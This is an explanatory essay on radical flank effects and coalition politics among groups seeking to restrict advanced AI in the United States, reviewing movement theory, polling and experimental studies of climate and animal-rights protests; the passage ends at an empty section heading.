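# Radical flank effects and coalition politics in movements to restrict advanced AI

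## The groups that want AI restricted and what each asks for

Movements to restrict advanced artificial intelligence (AI) draw on groups with little else in common. Labor unions want a say in how AI is used at work. Scholars of AI ethics want an end to discriminatory and intrusive uses of it. Populists on the left and right want to curb the companies that own it, and other campaigners fear that it could kill everyone. Parents, religious groups, and people who live near planned data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, have also joined.

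Scholars of social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for a gain or loss that a movement's more extreme groups cause for its more moderate ones. A coalition is a set of separate organizations that coordinate toward a shared goal while each keeps its own identity, members and aims. Applying either idea to AI requires some knowledge of who the groups are and what they can contribute. Much of the organizing happens in the United States, where members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

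The groups use the same words to mean different things. Gage points out in *AI Factions*, a running guide to American AI politics, that "safety" means preventing extinction to one camp, preventing bias to another and protecting children to a third. "Accountability" can mean testing models, or antitrust cases and subpoenas.

### Unions

Unions fear that employers will use AI to cut jobs and to weaken the workers who remain. They typically demand bargaining power. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main federation of American unions), argues that workers need a counterweight as employers deploy AI. Some union demands are already law in California. On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed workplace AI bills sponsored by the California Federation of Labor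 Unions (2026). Actors and screenwriters have a separate fight over consent and pay when companies train AI on their work.

Unions have millions of dues-paying members and long experience turning out voters, but they have no common position on AI. Construction unions profit from building data centers, while other unions worry about the AI that will run in them. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that labor's top leaders have held back because of this division.

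Even a single union can be hard to place. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill for a national moratorium on building new data centers, but she says the union does not support one. She has also taken up the warnings about extinction. VitalLaw's *LABOR NEWS—AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* quotes her as saying they are "no longer the stuff of science fiction."

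### AI ethics groups

AI ethics groups are mostly small organizations of researchers and advocates concerned with harm that AI already does: discriminatory software, surveillance, and the exploitation of workers whose labor goes into the systems. Two of the best known are the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. These groups' main resource is expertise, since they have no mass membership and little to spend on elections. By Gage's account, they compete for regulators' attention with the people who warn of extinction, whom some of them accuse of distracting from present harms.

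Consumer and civic organizations such as Consumer Reports and Public Citizen work on some of the same issues and have a much broader base of supporters. They matter to coalition politics because they have been willing to sign joint demands with almost all the other groups.

### Populists of left and right

Populists are concerned with who holds power. Gage describes left-wing populists as open to AI as a technology but hostile to the "tech oligarchy" behind it. Their organizers treat job loss or deepfakes as real grievances and also as a way to raise larger demands about wealth. Their main means of pressure is the data center moratorium, though some of them think it is the wrong thing to campaign for. A newer idea is a "token tax" on AI use, which would push the companies to negotiate.

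On the right, supporters of President Donald Trump's MAGA movement are at odds with the technology investors who also back him. Their prominent figures are Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley. International Viewpoint's *Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), an article in a socialist magazine, lists Bannon with Sanders and Senator Elizabeth Warren among those who want AI slowed or regulated. Populists have large audiences and, unlike most AI campaigners, votes in the Senate.

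### Existential-risk groups

These organizations want AI restricted mainly because it might kill or permanently disempower humanity. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes three that differ chiefly in method:

- Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024, practices civil disobedience. Police arrested three of its protesters in February 2025 after they blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.
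- PauseAI, a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma started in 2023, keeps its protests within the law. It wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems.
- ControlAI holds no demonstrations. It lobbies politicians, and has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk.

Older research and advocacy organizations back the protesters or keep some distance from them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants frontier development shut down. Coefficient Giving, the field's main funder, belongs to a more accommodating wing that Gage groups with the AI company Anthropic. Critics within the movement call Anthropic hypocritical, while its defenders call it the best hope. The movement to restrict AI also overlaps with AI ethics. Émile Torres, a leading critic of the AI safety movement, has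 publicly supported Stop AI.

These groups hold small protests, but they have technical credibility and, recently, campaign money, much of it from the AI industry. The only disclosed donor to Public First Action, a political organization that favors AI guardrails, is Anthropic, which gave $20 million.

### Data center neighbors, parents and religious groups

Local opponents of data centers fear higher electricity prices and heavy water use. They want to stop a particular project or win a moratorium in their town or state, and they can want that without having any opinion about superintelligence (AI that exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks). Most of the organizing is local, though the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) lobby on related federal bills. Their leverage comes from votes and from the many permits a builder needs. Gage cites a Data Center Watch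 count of 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026.

Parents' groups fear that chatbots and other AI products harm children. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want companies to check users' ages and to owe young users a duty of care, a legal obligation to protect them from harm. Digital-rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation agree that companies should be accountable for harm but oppose age checks, which they liken to an ID checkpoint on the internet. Religious groups bring in their congregations and get a hearing from conservatives whom secular campaigners seldom reach. Some have joined unions and political opponents in supporting the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

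### The demands side by side

A letter that twenty organizations sent to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026 gives a fair idea of how far agreement extends. The signers included Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the letter (ARI 2026), existential-risk groups (the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund), Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. No unions or environmental organizations signed. The signers asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They did not ask for a pause or a data center moratorium.

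The last of those requests concerns preemption, in which a federal rule cancels or blocks state laws on the same subject. Preemption can bring the groups' demands into conflict. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The draft offered something close to what safety groups want, but other groups would have borne the losses from the freeze. Unions and consumer advocates strongly opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group also complained, in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

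In the table, a dash means that the group has no clear common position.

| Group | Ban or pause on superintelligence | Data center moratorium | Licensing and testing | Company liability | Workplace bargaining rights | State laws free from preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unions | — | Divided; construction unions opposed, per Mills Rodrigo | Some support, from the AFT, per VitalLaw | — | Support, per Economic Policy Institute | Support, per Tech Times |
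| AI ethics and consumer groups | Individual support only, per Transformer | — | Support from consumer groups, per ARI | — | — | Support from consumer groups, per ARI |
| Populists | Some leaders want AI slowed or regulated, per International Viewpoint | Divided on the left, per Gage | — | Antitrust and subpoenas preferred on the left, per Gage | — | Support, left and right, per Gage |
| Existential-risk groups | Support, divided over how far to go, per Gage | — | Support, per ARI | — | — | Support, per ARI |
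| Data center neighbors | — | Support, mostly for local limits, per Gage | — | — | — | — |
| Parents' and family groups | — | — | Support, per ARI | Support for accountability, divided on remedies, per Gage | — | Support, per ARI |

The most widely shared demand, made by nearly every group, is to keep existing state laws. The two demands that would bring the most change, a halt to superintelligence and a halt to data centers, each come from one or two groups, and the other groups are divided over them.

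### The case against restrictions

Opponents of restrictions include Trump, the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks. They mainly argue that if the United States slows down and China does not, China will take the lead in a technology with great military uses. This argument is strongest against a slowdown in one country alone, and some campaigners respond by asking for an international one. International Viewpoint reports that 1,300 researchers and other employees of AI firms asked the US government to support a joint effort to pace the most advanced AI development.

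The next argument against restricting AI is economic growth, which has solid support in construction figures. Mills Rodrigo reports that data centers accounted for all of the growth in private nonresidential building in July 2026, while the rest of that market was shrinking. Technology investors add that companies need one national framework in place of many state laws. Supporters also expect gains in science and medicine. Industry leaders regularly predict that AI will cure cancer, and if they are right, more people will die if it is delayed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found Americans optimistic about scientific advances from AI even as they wanted its development slowed.

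Leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). The industry as a whole is not united in supporting restrictions.

### What the public thinks, and why Congress has not followed

Majorities in both parties now think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, found that 64 percent held this view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. About eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give high priority to protecting workers.

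*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from the same month, found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked to choose, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent about AI agents acting on their own. 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

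The parties may be diverging in how much they worry that AI will end humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45 percent to 44 percent.

Numbers like these give politicians a reason to sound worried but much less guidance on what to vote for. Republicans care more than Democrats about growth and competing with China, while Democrats care more about the environment. Voters who want AI restricted have no obvious party to choose, and 39 percent of adults told AP-NORC that they trust neither party to handle the issue. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson in September to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, but as the minority they could not set the schedule.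 *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) identified only one AI measure that Congress might finish before the midterm elections, a bill on electricity costs that it called relatively toothless.

Money is another obstacle, though a less decisive one than campaigners often suppose. Gage counts more than $185 million raised by AI industry political committees and nonprofits for the 2026 elections. The Guardrails Alliance, a committee of tech workers and unions, set out to counter them with $5 million (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*), though Gage counts $742,000 for it. Yet in a Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat, committees favoring AI safety spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, the sponsor of a state AI law, compared with $8.2 million from an industry committee, and Bores lost 39 percent to 35.

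The permitting bill that Congress passed on December 1, 2026 shows how organized interests can outweigh a broad but scattered majority. Mills Rodrigo cites a Gallup figure that seven in ten Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area. *House Passes Permitting Bill With Support From 46 Democrats* (Williams, 2026) reported that the bill, which speeds federal approval of data centers and other projects, passed the House by 249 to 176 with 46 Democrats in favor. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and environmental groups opposed it. Labor unions, clean-energy trade groups, oil companies and technology companies backed it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's reporting. Its nearly 500 pages also covered power lines, gas pipelines, public transit and affordable housing, so a member could have voted for it for reasons unrelated to AI. Opponents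 of data centers did get some of what they wanted, because the bill makes new ones pay the energy costs they impose on the grid, and governors can still restrict or block them.

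## What a radical flank effect is

A radical flank effect is positive when a movement's radicals help its moderates, and negative when they hurt them. "Radical" and "moderate" are relative terms. In the encyclopedia entry *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines says they depend on how legitimate a group's goals, rhetoric and tactics seem to the outside audiences that matter to it. A group can therefore go from radical to moderate without doing anything new. The NAACP is the usual example of a moderate group in this literature, but people once considered it radical.

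It is hard to show that radicals caused moderates to do better or worse. A researcher would have to compare how the moderates did with how they would have done without the radicals, and only the first can be observed. Radicals and moderates often do well in the same years because the public has become interested in their issue. Causation can also run the other way. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that a group may turn to radical tactics as a last resort because a moderate rival is winning the attention. Someone who later sees radicals alongside successful moderates may wrongly credit the radicals.

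### From Freeman to Haines

The political scientist Jo Freeman introduced the term "radical flank" in 1975, in *The Politics of Women's Liberation*. She used it for the more revolutionary women's groups, which made other feminists look respectable by comparison. In her account, lesbian and socialist feminists improved the bargaining position of reform organizations such as the National Organization for Women. *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?* (Chenoweth and Schock, 2015) notes that Freeman also saw the radicals pushing mainstream groups to do more than they would have done on their own, an influence that doesn't depend on how outsiders see the movement.

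The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" and tried to measure the effect, first in a 1984 article on the funding of civil rights groups from 1957 to 1970 and then in a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*. In the book, he argued that growing radicalism had helped the mainstream organizations succeed, contrary to the belief of many people that Black militants had set off a "white backlash" that hurt the whole civil rights movement.

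### Haines's study of civil rights funding

Haines's main measure was outside income, which he called "exogenous income" and which included money from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations, social clubs and government. As radicalism grows, the moderates' outside income should fall if radicals scare donors away from the whole movement, and rise if radicals make the moderates look like the better alternative.

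Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of the book, gives the seven organizations in Haines's order, from the most moderate to the most radical:

1. National Urban League
2. NAACP
3. Legal Defense and Educational Fund, which began as the NAACP's legal arm
4. Southern Regional Council
5. Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led by Martin Luther King Jr.
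6. Congress of Racial Equality (CORE)
7. Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC)

The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957 onward, and the movement's total rose dramatically during the 1960s. After 1965, outside income generally fell at CORE and SNCC, the two most radical groups on the list. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income.

Haines's financial data are poor. He had to estimate or omit 46 percent of the outside income, and King's organization and CORE would not release their complete financial records. His figures were much better for moderate groups such as the NAACP. Since his thesis is about the moderates' income, the gaps weaken it less than the 46 percent suggests. They are a bigger problem for any claim about how much money the radicals lost. Morgan questions the choice of organizations. Haines argues that the growing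 appeal of the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers made moderates more acceptable, but he tracks no income for either group, perhaps because nobody had reliable figures.

Even complete accounts would not show why donors gave. Donors had other reasons to support civil rights groups in the 1960s, including the moderates' own actions. According to a history by the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favored established organizations working in education and law. Haines's theory would predict this, but a cautious foundation might have favored the same organizations even without any radicals.

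Haines also looked at four major laws that Congress passed in 1964 and 1965, during a racial crisis: the Civil Rights Act, the Voting Rights Act, an anti-poverty law and a law on federal aid to schools. The laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League, so Haines counts them as positive flank effects, in which officials who had to choose between moderate and radical demands chose the moderate ones. Morgan's summary includes the Black Panthers among the groups whose actual or threatened violence prompted legislation, but the party did not exist until October 1966, after all four laws had passed. The argument therefore has to rest on earlier radicals and on the general unrest.

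Haines made a positive effect on funding plausible for the civil rights movement, but his evidence doesn't go much further. One sociologist's endorsement on the publisher's page credits him with proving a net benefit "beyond a doubt", which is too strong for a study of one movement with so many missing figures. Broader studies also give that claim little support. Chenoweth and Schock cite William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups, drawn at random from 1800 to 1945, which found that less militant groups did no better when a more militant one was pursuing the same general interests. *A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (2015) describes the earlier literature as inconclusive and often specific to single cases.

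### Radical demands, radical tactics and four kinds of result

A group can be radical in its demands or its tactics. Chenoweth and Schock add rhetoric and unwillingness to compromise as a further criterion, and they criticize researchers for often conflating all of these. In practice, a group may be radical in one respect but not another. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to shut down frontier AI development, which is a radical demand, but it pursues this through research and advocacy. Someone who lies down in front of a bulldozer to get a data center moved half a mile has a modest demand but uses a radical tactic.

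Audiences may tolerate radical demands but punish radical tactics. Chenoweth and Schock cite Deana Rohlinger's work on the American anti-abortion movement, in which moderate organizations could benefit from others' more extreme rhetoric but had to distance themselves once those others turned violent. Simpson and colleagues varied demands and tactics separately in experiments and found that tactics accounted for most of the effect.

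"Gain" and "loss" need the same care. Radicals can affect at least four things that moderates care about:

- public support;
- funding;
- access to decision-makers, and the concessions that come from it;
- repression, meaning arrests, prosecutions and restrictions on protest.

These can move in opposite directions within a single campaign. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty formed in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, the largest animal-testing laboratory in Europe. Its moderates held sit-ins and protests while a covert wing sabotaged property and attacked executives. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The ‘Radical Flank Effect’* summarizes a study based on interviews with moderate activists and the laboratory's executives. Business partners said they had cut ties with Huntingdon for ethical reasons, but the executives thought the main reason was fear of the radicals. Public approval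 of the campaign fell as the violence grew, which made it easier for the government to act against the campaign. The police went after the moderate organizers, who were easier to find and had not condemned the covert wing. As the radicals lost the ability to intimidate, businesses began to return to Huntingdon.

A researcher would have reported a positive flank effect after measuring only concessions and stopping early, but a negative one after measuring public approval or arrests. Chenoweth and Schock raise a related objection to Haines, that money and attention are means to an end and a movement can gain both while becoming less likely to achieve its goals.

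### Backlash and the range of respectable ideas

Radical tactics usually make people like the radicals less. A flank effect is an effect on the moderates, so this backlash becomes a negative flank effect only if the dislike spreads to them. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but raised support for a milder group in the same movement. A poll showing that most people disapprove of a blockade is therefore weak evidence that the blockade hurt anyone other than its participants.

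The same caution applies when radicals do well. Gamson also found that groups willing to use force tended to be more successful than groups that were not. This finding is about the militants' own success, so it is compatible with his other finding that they did not help their more moderate allies.

People also confuse flank effects with a shift in the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public treats as respectable. Radicals may widen that range by repeating a demand until it stops sounding strange. The two often go together, but either can happen alone. For example, a moderate group can look better next to a radical one while the radical demand stays as unpopular as ever, which is a flank effect without a shift in the window. A shift in the window can also cause a negative flank effect if the radical demand becomes respectable and the moderates' supporters and donors no longer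 see a reason to settle for less.

### How radicals help or hurt moderates

Contrast makes a milder group look more reasonable, even if it has changed nothing, because people judge it against a group that blocks traffic or destroys property. Simpson and colleagues add that people tend to think of themselves as reasonable, so they identify more with a group that seems reasonable, which leads them to support it more. Companies can benefit in the same way. When BP acknowledged in 1997 that humans were changing the climate, it looked moderate partly because ExxonMobil was still denying it.

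Radicals can help moderates by creating a crisis that authorities want to end, even if the public dislikes everyone involved. The crisis might involve disorder, lost business or bad publicity. If the authorities are unwilling to reward the radicals or cannot meet their demands, they turn to moderates whose demands they can accept. When the Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply chain Staples with protests over recycled paper, Staples asked the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund for help. Some employers and governments made a similar choice when they accepted unions to head off demands for workers' control.

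Guilt by association has the opposite effect to contrast. People who see the radicals and dislike them treat the moderates as more of the same and withdraw their support. Psychologists call this assimilation. According to Chenoweth and Schock, it can lead the authorities to repress everyone, reduce participation, drive away outside supporters, and make it harder for the movement to build coalitions.

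Whether radicals help moderates by contrast or hurt them by association depends largely on whether the audience sees two groups or one. Moderates can distinguish themselves by criticizing the radicals. Opponents can try to blur the distinction by blaming moderates for whatever the radicals do, which is easier when the public is already polarized. Simpson and colleagues suggest that timing also matters, because people who encounter both groups close together are more likely to compare them, while a longer gap may let an impression of the radicals affect their view of the whole movement.

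Open conflict inside a movement can therefore help it. *Are You One of Those Women?* (McCammon, Bergner and Arch, 2015) examines the campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment in Texas from the late 1950s to the early 1970s. Disputes among the women's groups let the moderates publicly distance themselves from the radicals, which helped the moderates appeal to politicians. A movement's stage may matter too. Belinda Robnett and Rebecca Trammell argued in a 2004 conference paper that radicals help most at the height of protest, before the movement has won concessions, and may damage the moderates' image once the movement is in decline.

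Chenoweth and Schock list two more ways radicals might help. The radicals' more defiant culture can spread to moderates and bring more people out to protest, and armed groups have sometimes protected unarmed activists from attack.

### Gupta's table and game

The political scientist Devashree Gupta pointed out in 2002 that the radicals' own fortunes matter as well, and sorted the possible outcomes by who gains and who loses:

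| | Moderates gain | Moderates lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Radicals gain** | The whole movement grows stronger | The movement radicalizes and moderates leave (negative flank effect) |
| **Radicals lose** | The movement wins mild concessions and becomes more moderate (positive flank effect) | The whole movement grows weaker |

Gupta's labels are narrower than Haines's. If radicals win a victory that moderates share, Haines's definition counts it as a positive effect, while Gupta calls it a strengthening of the whole movement. If radicals provoke a crackdown that ruins both groups, Haines's definition counts the harm to moderates as a negative effect, while Gupta calls it a general weakening. Taken at face value, the civil rights funding data belong in the lower left, because the moderates' income rose and, after 1965, that of CORE and SNCC fell.

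Gupta also identified five conditions that determine whether an effect occurs and in which direction. *Harmony in Discord* (Rooney, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, sets them out and applies them to the civil rights movement. A flank effect occurs only if the movement is divided and outsiders notice the division. Its direction then depends on whether the moderates can and will distinguish themselves from the radicals, how vulnerable the authorities are, and how great a burden concessions would place on them. That burden includes spending money, changing policy and angering their own supporters.

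She turned these conditions into a simple game. The moderates first choose whether to distance themselves from the radicals. The authorities then choose whether to concede. If they refuse, the result depends on whether they are strong enough to suppress the movement.

| Moderates' choice | Authorities concede | Strong authorities refuse | Weak authorities refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance themselves | Only the moderates gain | Authorities repress the whole movement | The movement radicalizes and the moderates lose |
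| Stay close to the radicals | The whole movement gains | Authorities repress the whole movement | The whole movement wins |

In this table, distancing looks like a bad choice for moderates. Strong authorities that refuse to concede repress them either way. If weak authorities refuse, moderates who have distanced themselves lose ground to the radicals instead of sharing in a victory. But distancing may change what the authorities choose. Governments would rather make no concessions, but if they have to deal with someone they prefer moderates, and a clear break helps them tell moderates from radicals. However, condemning the radicals can reduce support for the whole movement. Charles Dobson, who wrote a handbook for activists, observed that the shrewdest moderates denounce extremists while quietly encouraging them.

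### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose the authorities lose 4 units by making a concession to the moderates and lose 10 units if the unrest continues. The concession ends the unrest with probability *p*. If the authorities refuse, the unrest is certain to continue.

Refusing leads to a loss of 10. Conceding leads to a certain loss of 4, plus a loss of 10 if the unrest continues anyway, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. The expected loss from conceding is therefore 4 + 10(1 − *p*).

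- At *p* = 0.6, conceding costs 4 + 10 × 0.4 = 8. This is less than 10, so the authorities concede.
- At *p* = 0.3, conceding costs 4 + 10 × 0.7 = 11. This is more than 10, so they refuse.

The authorities can expect to lose the same amount under either option when *p* = 0.4, which is the loss from the concession divided by the loss from the unrest. The unrest is equally bad in both cases, so the decision depends on how likely a deal is to end it. Moderates who cannot calm the radicals have little to offer the authorities, however frightening the radicals are.

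The moderates can still ask for less. If the concession costs 2, then at *p* = 0.3 the expected cost of conceding is 2 + 7 = 9, and the authorities accept. This is one reason to expect crises to produce mild concessions. The moderates also do not need the radicals to obey them. If the concession satisfies enough of the radicals' followers, the unrest may end even if the radical leaders still denounce the deal.

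More powerful radicals have two opposing effects. If they double the cost of unrest to 20, the authorities will concede at any *p* above 0.2, so a *p* of 0.3 is now enough. But radicals with that much power may see no reason to stop just because someone else got a deal, which would lower *p*. If *p* falls to 0.1, conceding costs 4 + 18 = 22, which is more than the cost of unrest, and the authorities refuse again. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference abstract whose examples include Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, also argues that weak radical flanks tend to help a movement and strong ones tend to hurt it. Its explanation is different, mainly that strong flanks damage the movement's credibility and muddle its message.

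Two changes to the assumptions make a concession less likely. First, if a crackdown is certain to end the unrest at a loss of 6, the authorities will prefer it to a concession that works six times in ten (*p* = 0.6), because conceding means a loss of 8. Gupta's strong authorities are in this position. Second, if the unrest has an even chance of dying out by itself, refusing means a loss of only 5, and the same concession is no longer worth making.

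Small protests can fail because the unrest hurts the authorities less than a concession would. If the authorities would lose 3 from the unrest and 4 from the concession, they will refuse even when the moderates can guarantee calm. A small radical group may still help the moderates through contrast, but not by creating a crisis.

Distancing also looks more complicated given these numbers. A public break with the radicals shows the authorities that the moderates are a separate group they can deal with, but the moderates may also lose whatever influence they had over the radicals, which lowers *p*. Moderates who condemn the radicals too thoroughly may therefore get a meeting with the authorities but have nothing to offer them.

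## What experiments and surveys show about public support

Since 2020, researchers have tested flank effects directly, mostly in climate and animal campaigns. They usually assign people at random to read different descriptions of a protest, then ask everyone the same questions. Because assignment is random, with enough participants any sizable difference in the answers comes from the text. This avoids the main weakness of the historical studies, but reading about a blockade for a minute is not much like living through a year of them.

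Almost every study that measures attitudes toward protesters finds that disruptive tactics make people like them less. Results conflict on whether a more moderate group benefits and whether support for the policy falls.

### Experiments with invented groups

Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,772 participants in all. In the first, on animal rights, everyone read about two invented organizations. The first organization came in four versions, which varied its demands and tactics. Its demands were either mild (better conditions on factory farms and less meat in people's diets) or radical (an end to eating animals or using anything made from them). Its tactics were also either mild (marches and teach-ins) or radical (blocking traffic, throwing animal blood and entrails over streets and delivery trucks, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers).

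Everyone then read the same account of the second organization, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held demonstrations with singing and speeches. Support for it averaged 5.01 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about mild tactics and 5.25 among those who had read about radical ones. In the second experiment, which used climate groups and a 100-point scale, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Willingness to sign a petition or attend an event for it rose from 48.9 to 53.1.

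Support for the first animal group was 3.94 when it used mild tactics and 2.99 when it used radical ones, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

Radical demands did little for moderate groups. In the animal experiment, they made people identify somewhat more with the moderate group but did not change support for it. The climate experiment compared a demand to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years with a demand to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The more radical demand had no significant effect on any measure of the moderate group, but it hurt the group that made it. In the animal experiment, radical demands cut support for the group making them from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the drop caused by radical tactics. An AI group that makes drastic demands by lawful means might therefore lose support without helping more moderate groups.

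The moderates also seemed to gain more from radical tactics when the radicals' demands were mild. In the animal experiment, these tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the radicals' demands were mild and by 0.05 points when they were radical. In the climate experiment, the gains were 5.1 and 2.6 points, respectively. Chance could explain the difference in each experiment, so the evidence is only suggestive.

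No participants in the experiments read about the moderate group alone. Those who did not read about radical tactics read about a second moderate group instead. The results therefore show that moderates do better alongside radicals than alongside other moderates, but do not quite establish that they do better because radicals exist. The radical tactics were also harsh, so the findings may not apply to milder ones such as sitting in a road. The radical climate group, for example, damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

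### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

The best-known evidence from a real campaign concerns Just Stop Oil, a British group that used civil disobedience against fossil fuels. In November 2022, its activists spent a working week climbing gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopping traffic. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) compares surveys of the same people taken just before and just after the protests. Of the 1,741 people in the first survey, 1,415 also answered the second. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, an older, more moderate environmental organization, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent.

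A before-and-after survey with no control group cannot show why opinion changed. The blockade overlapped with COP27, that year's United Nations climate summit, which ran from November 6 to 18 and put climate change in the news. Support for climate policies also rose between the two surveys, and Social Change Lab, the research organization behind them, attributes most of that increase to the summit.

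The study offers a better argument for a radical flank effect than its headline figure. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to warm more to Friends of the Earth, but they did not become more supportive of climate policy. If coverage of the summit explained everything, increased awareness of Just Stop Oil should have gone along with increased support for climate policy too.

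This makes a flank effect more plausible but doesn't establish it. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about Just Stop Oil and about environmental groups in general. The survey also asked about the two organizations together, which Social Change Lab acknowledges may have sharpened the contrast between them.

The association is also too weak to explain most of the change. Each extra point of awareness went with about 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so if both figures are in scale points, awareness accounts for about 0.02 of the 0.06-point rise in support. The summit is the obvious candidate for the rest.

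### Studies that find little or no gain for moderates

The strongest evidence against a positive effect comes from France. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, nearly three times as many people as in Simpson's two experiments combined. The researchers preregistered it, committing to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Participants either read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transportation or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme actions reduced support for the group that carried them out and had no detectable effect on support for a more moderate climate group. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, each condition had about 1,600 participants, which should have been enough to detect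 a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found.

Smaller experiments have had mixed results on whether a violent group raises support for a peaceful one. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) tested this with fake newspaper articles about pairs of protest groups. In a British study, the groups objected to a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful group was 3.36 out of 7 when the other group was also peaceful and 4.12 when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard. In an American study of a campaign against fracking, the peaceful group's support was 3.56 with a peaceful second group and 3.83 with a violent one, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

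In the British study, participants rated the moderates as slightly more extreme beside a violent group (2.32 compared with 2.08) but still supported them more. This also fits poorly with the usual explanation that moderates gain support because they look milder by contrast.

The finding has not held up well since. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated the British experiment with 127 Americans and found almost no difference in support for the peaceful group, about 0.03 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), compared with 0.50 in the original. With so small a sample, the margin of error runs from roughly −0.3 to +0.4, so the result is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the original but consistent with a small one. The participants were also less conservative than the British ones and included fewer women. In an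 earlier plan to repeat the American study, Kane calculated that reliably detecting its effect of 0.16 would take 615 people in each group, whereas Dasch and colleagues had about 150.

In Germany, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, tested whether a disruptive protest would affect feelings toward Fridays for Future, a real, moderate climate movement known for school strikes. In June 2023 they gave 1,698 volunteers a fictional news report about a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters stood in a park, and in another they blocked the street. Average approval of the action on an 11-point scale was 8.0 for the park protest and 5.9 for the blockade. Feelings toward Fridays for Future did not change.

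That null result is weaker evidence than it looks, because feelings toward Last Generation, the group best known for blocking German roads, did not change either. Germans had already seen so much coverage of blockades that they probably learned nothing new from one more report. Even among participants who read about the protest in the park, 23 percent thought the activists had blocked a street.

### Whether support for the cause falls

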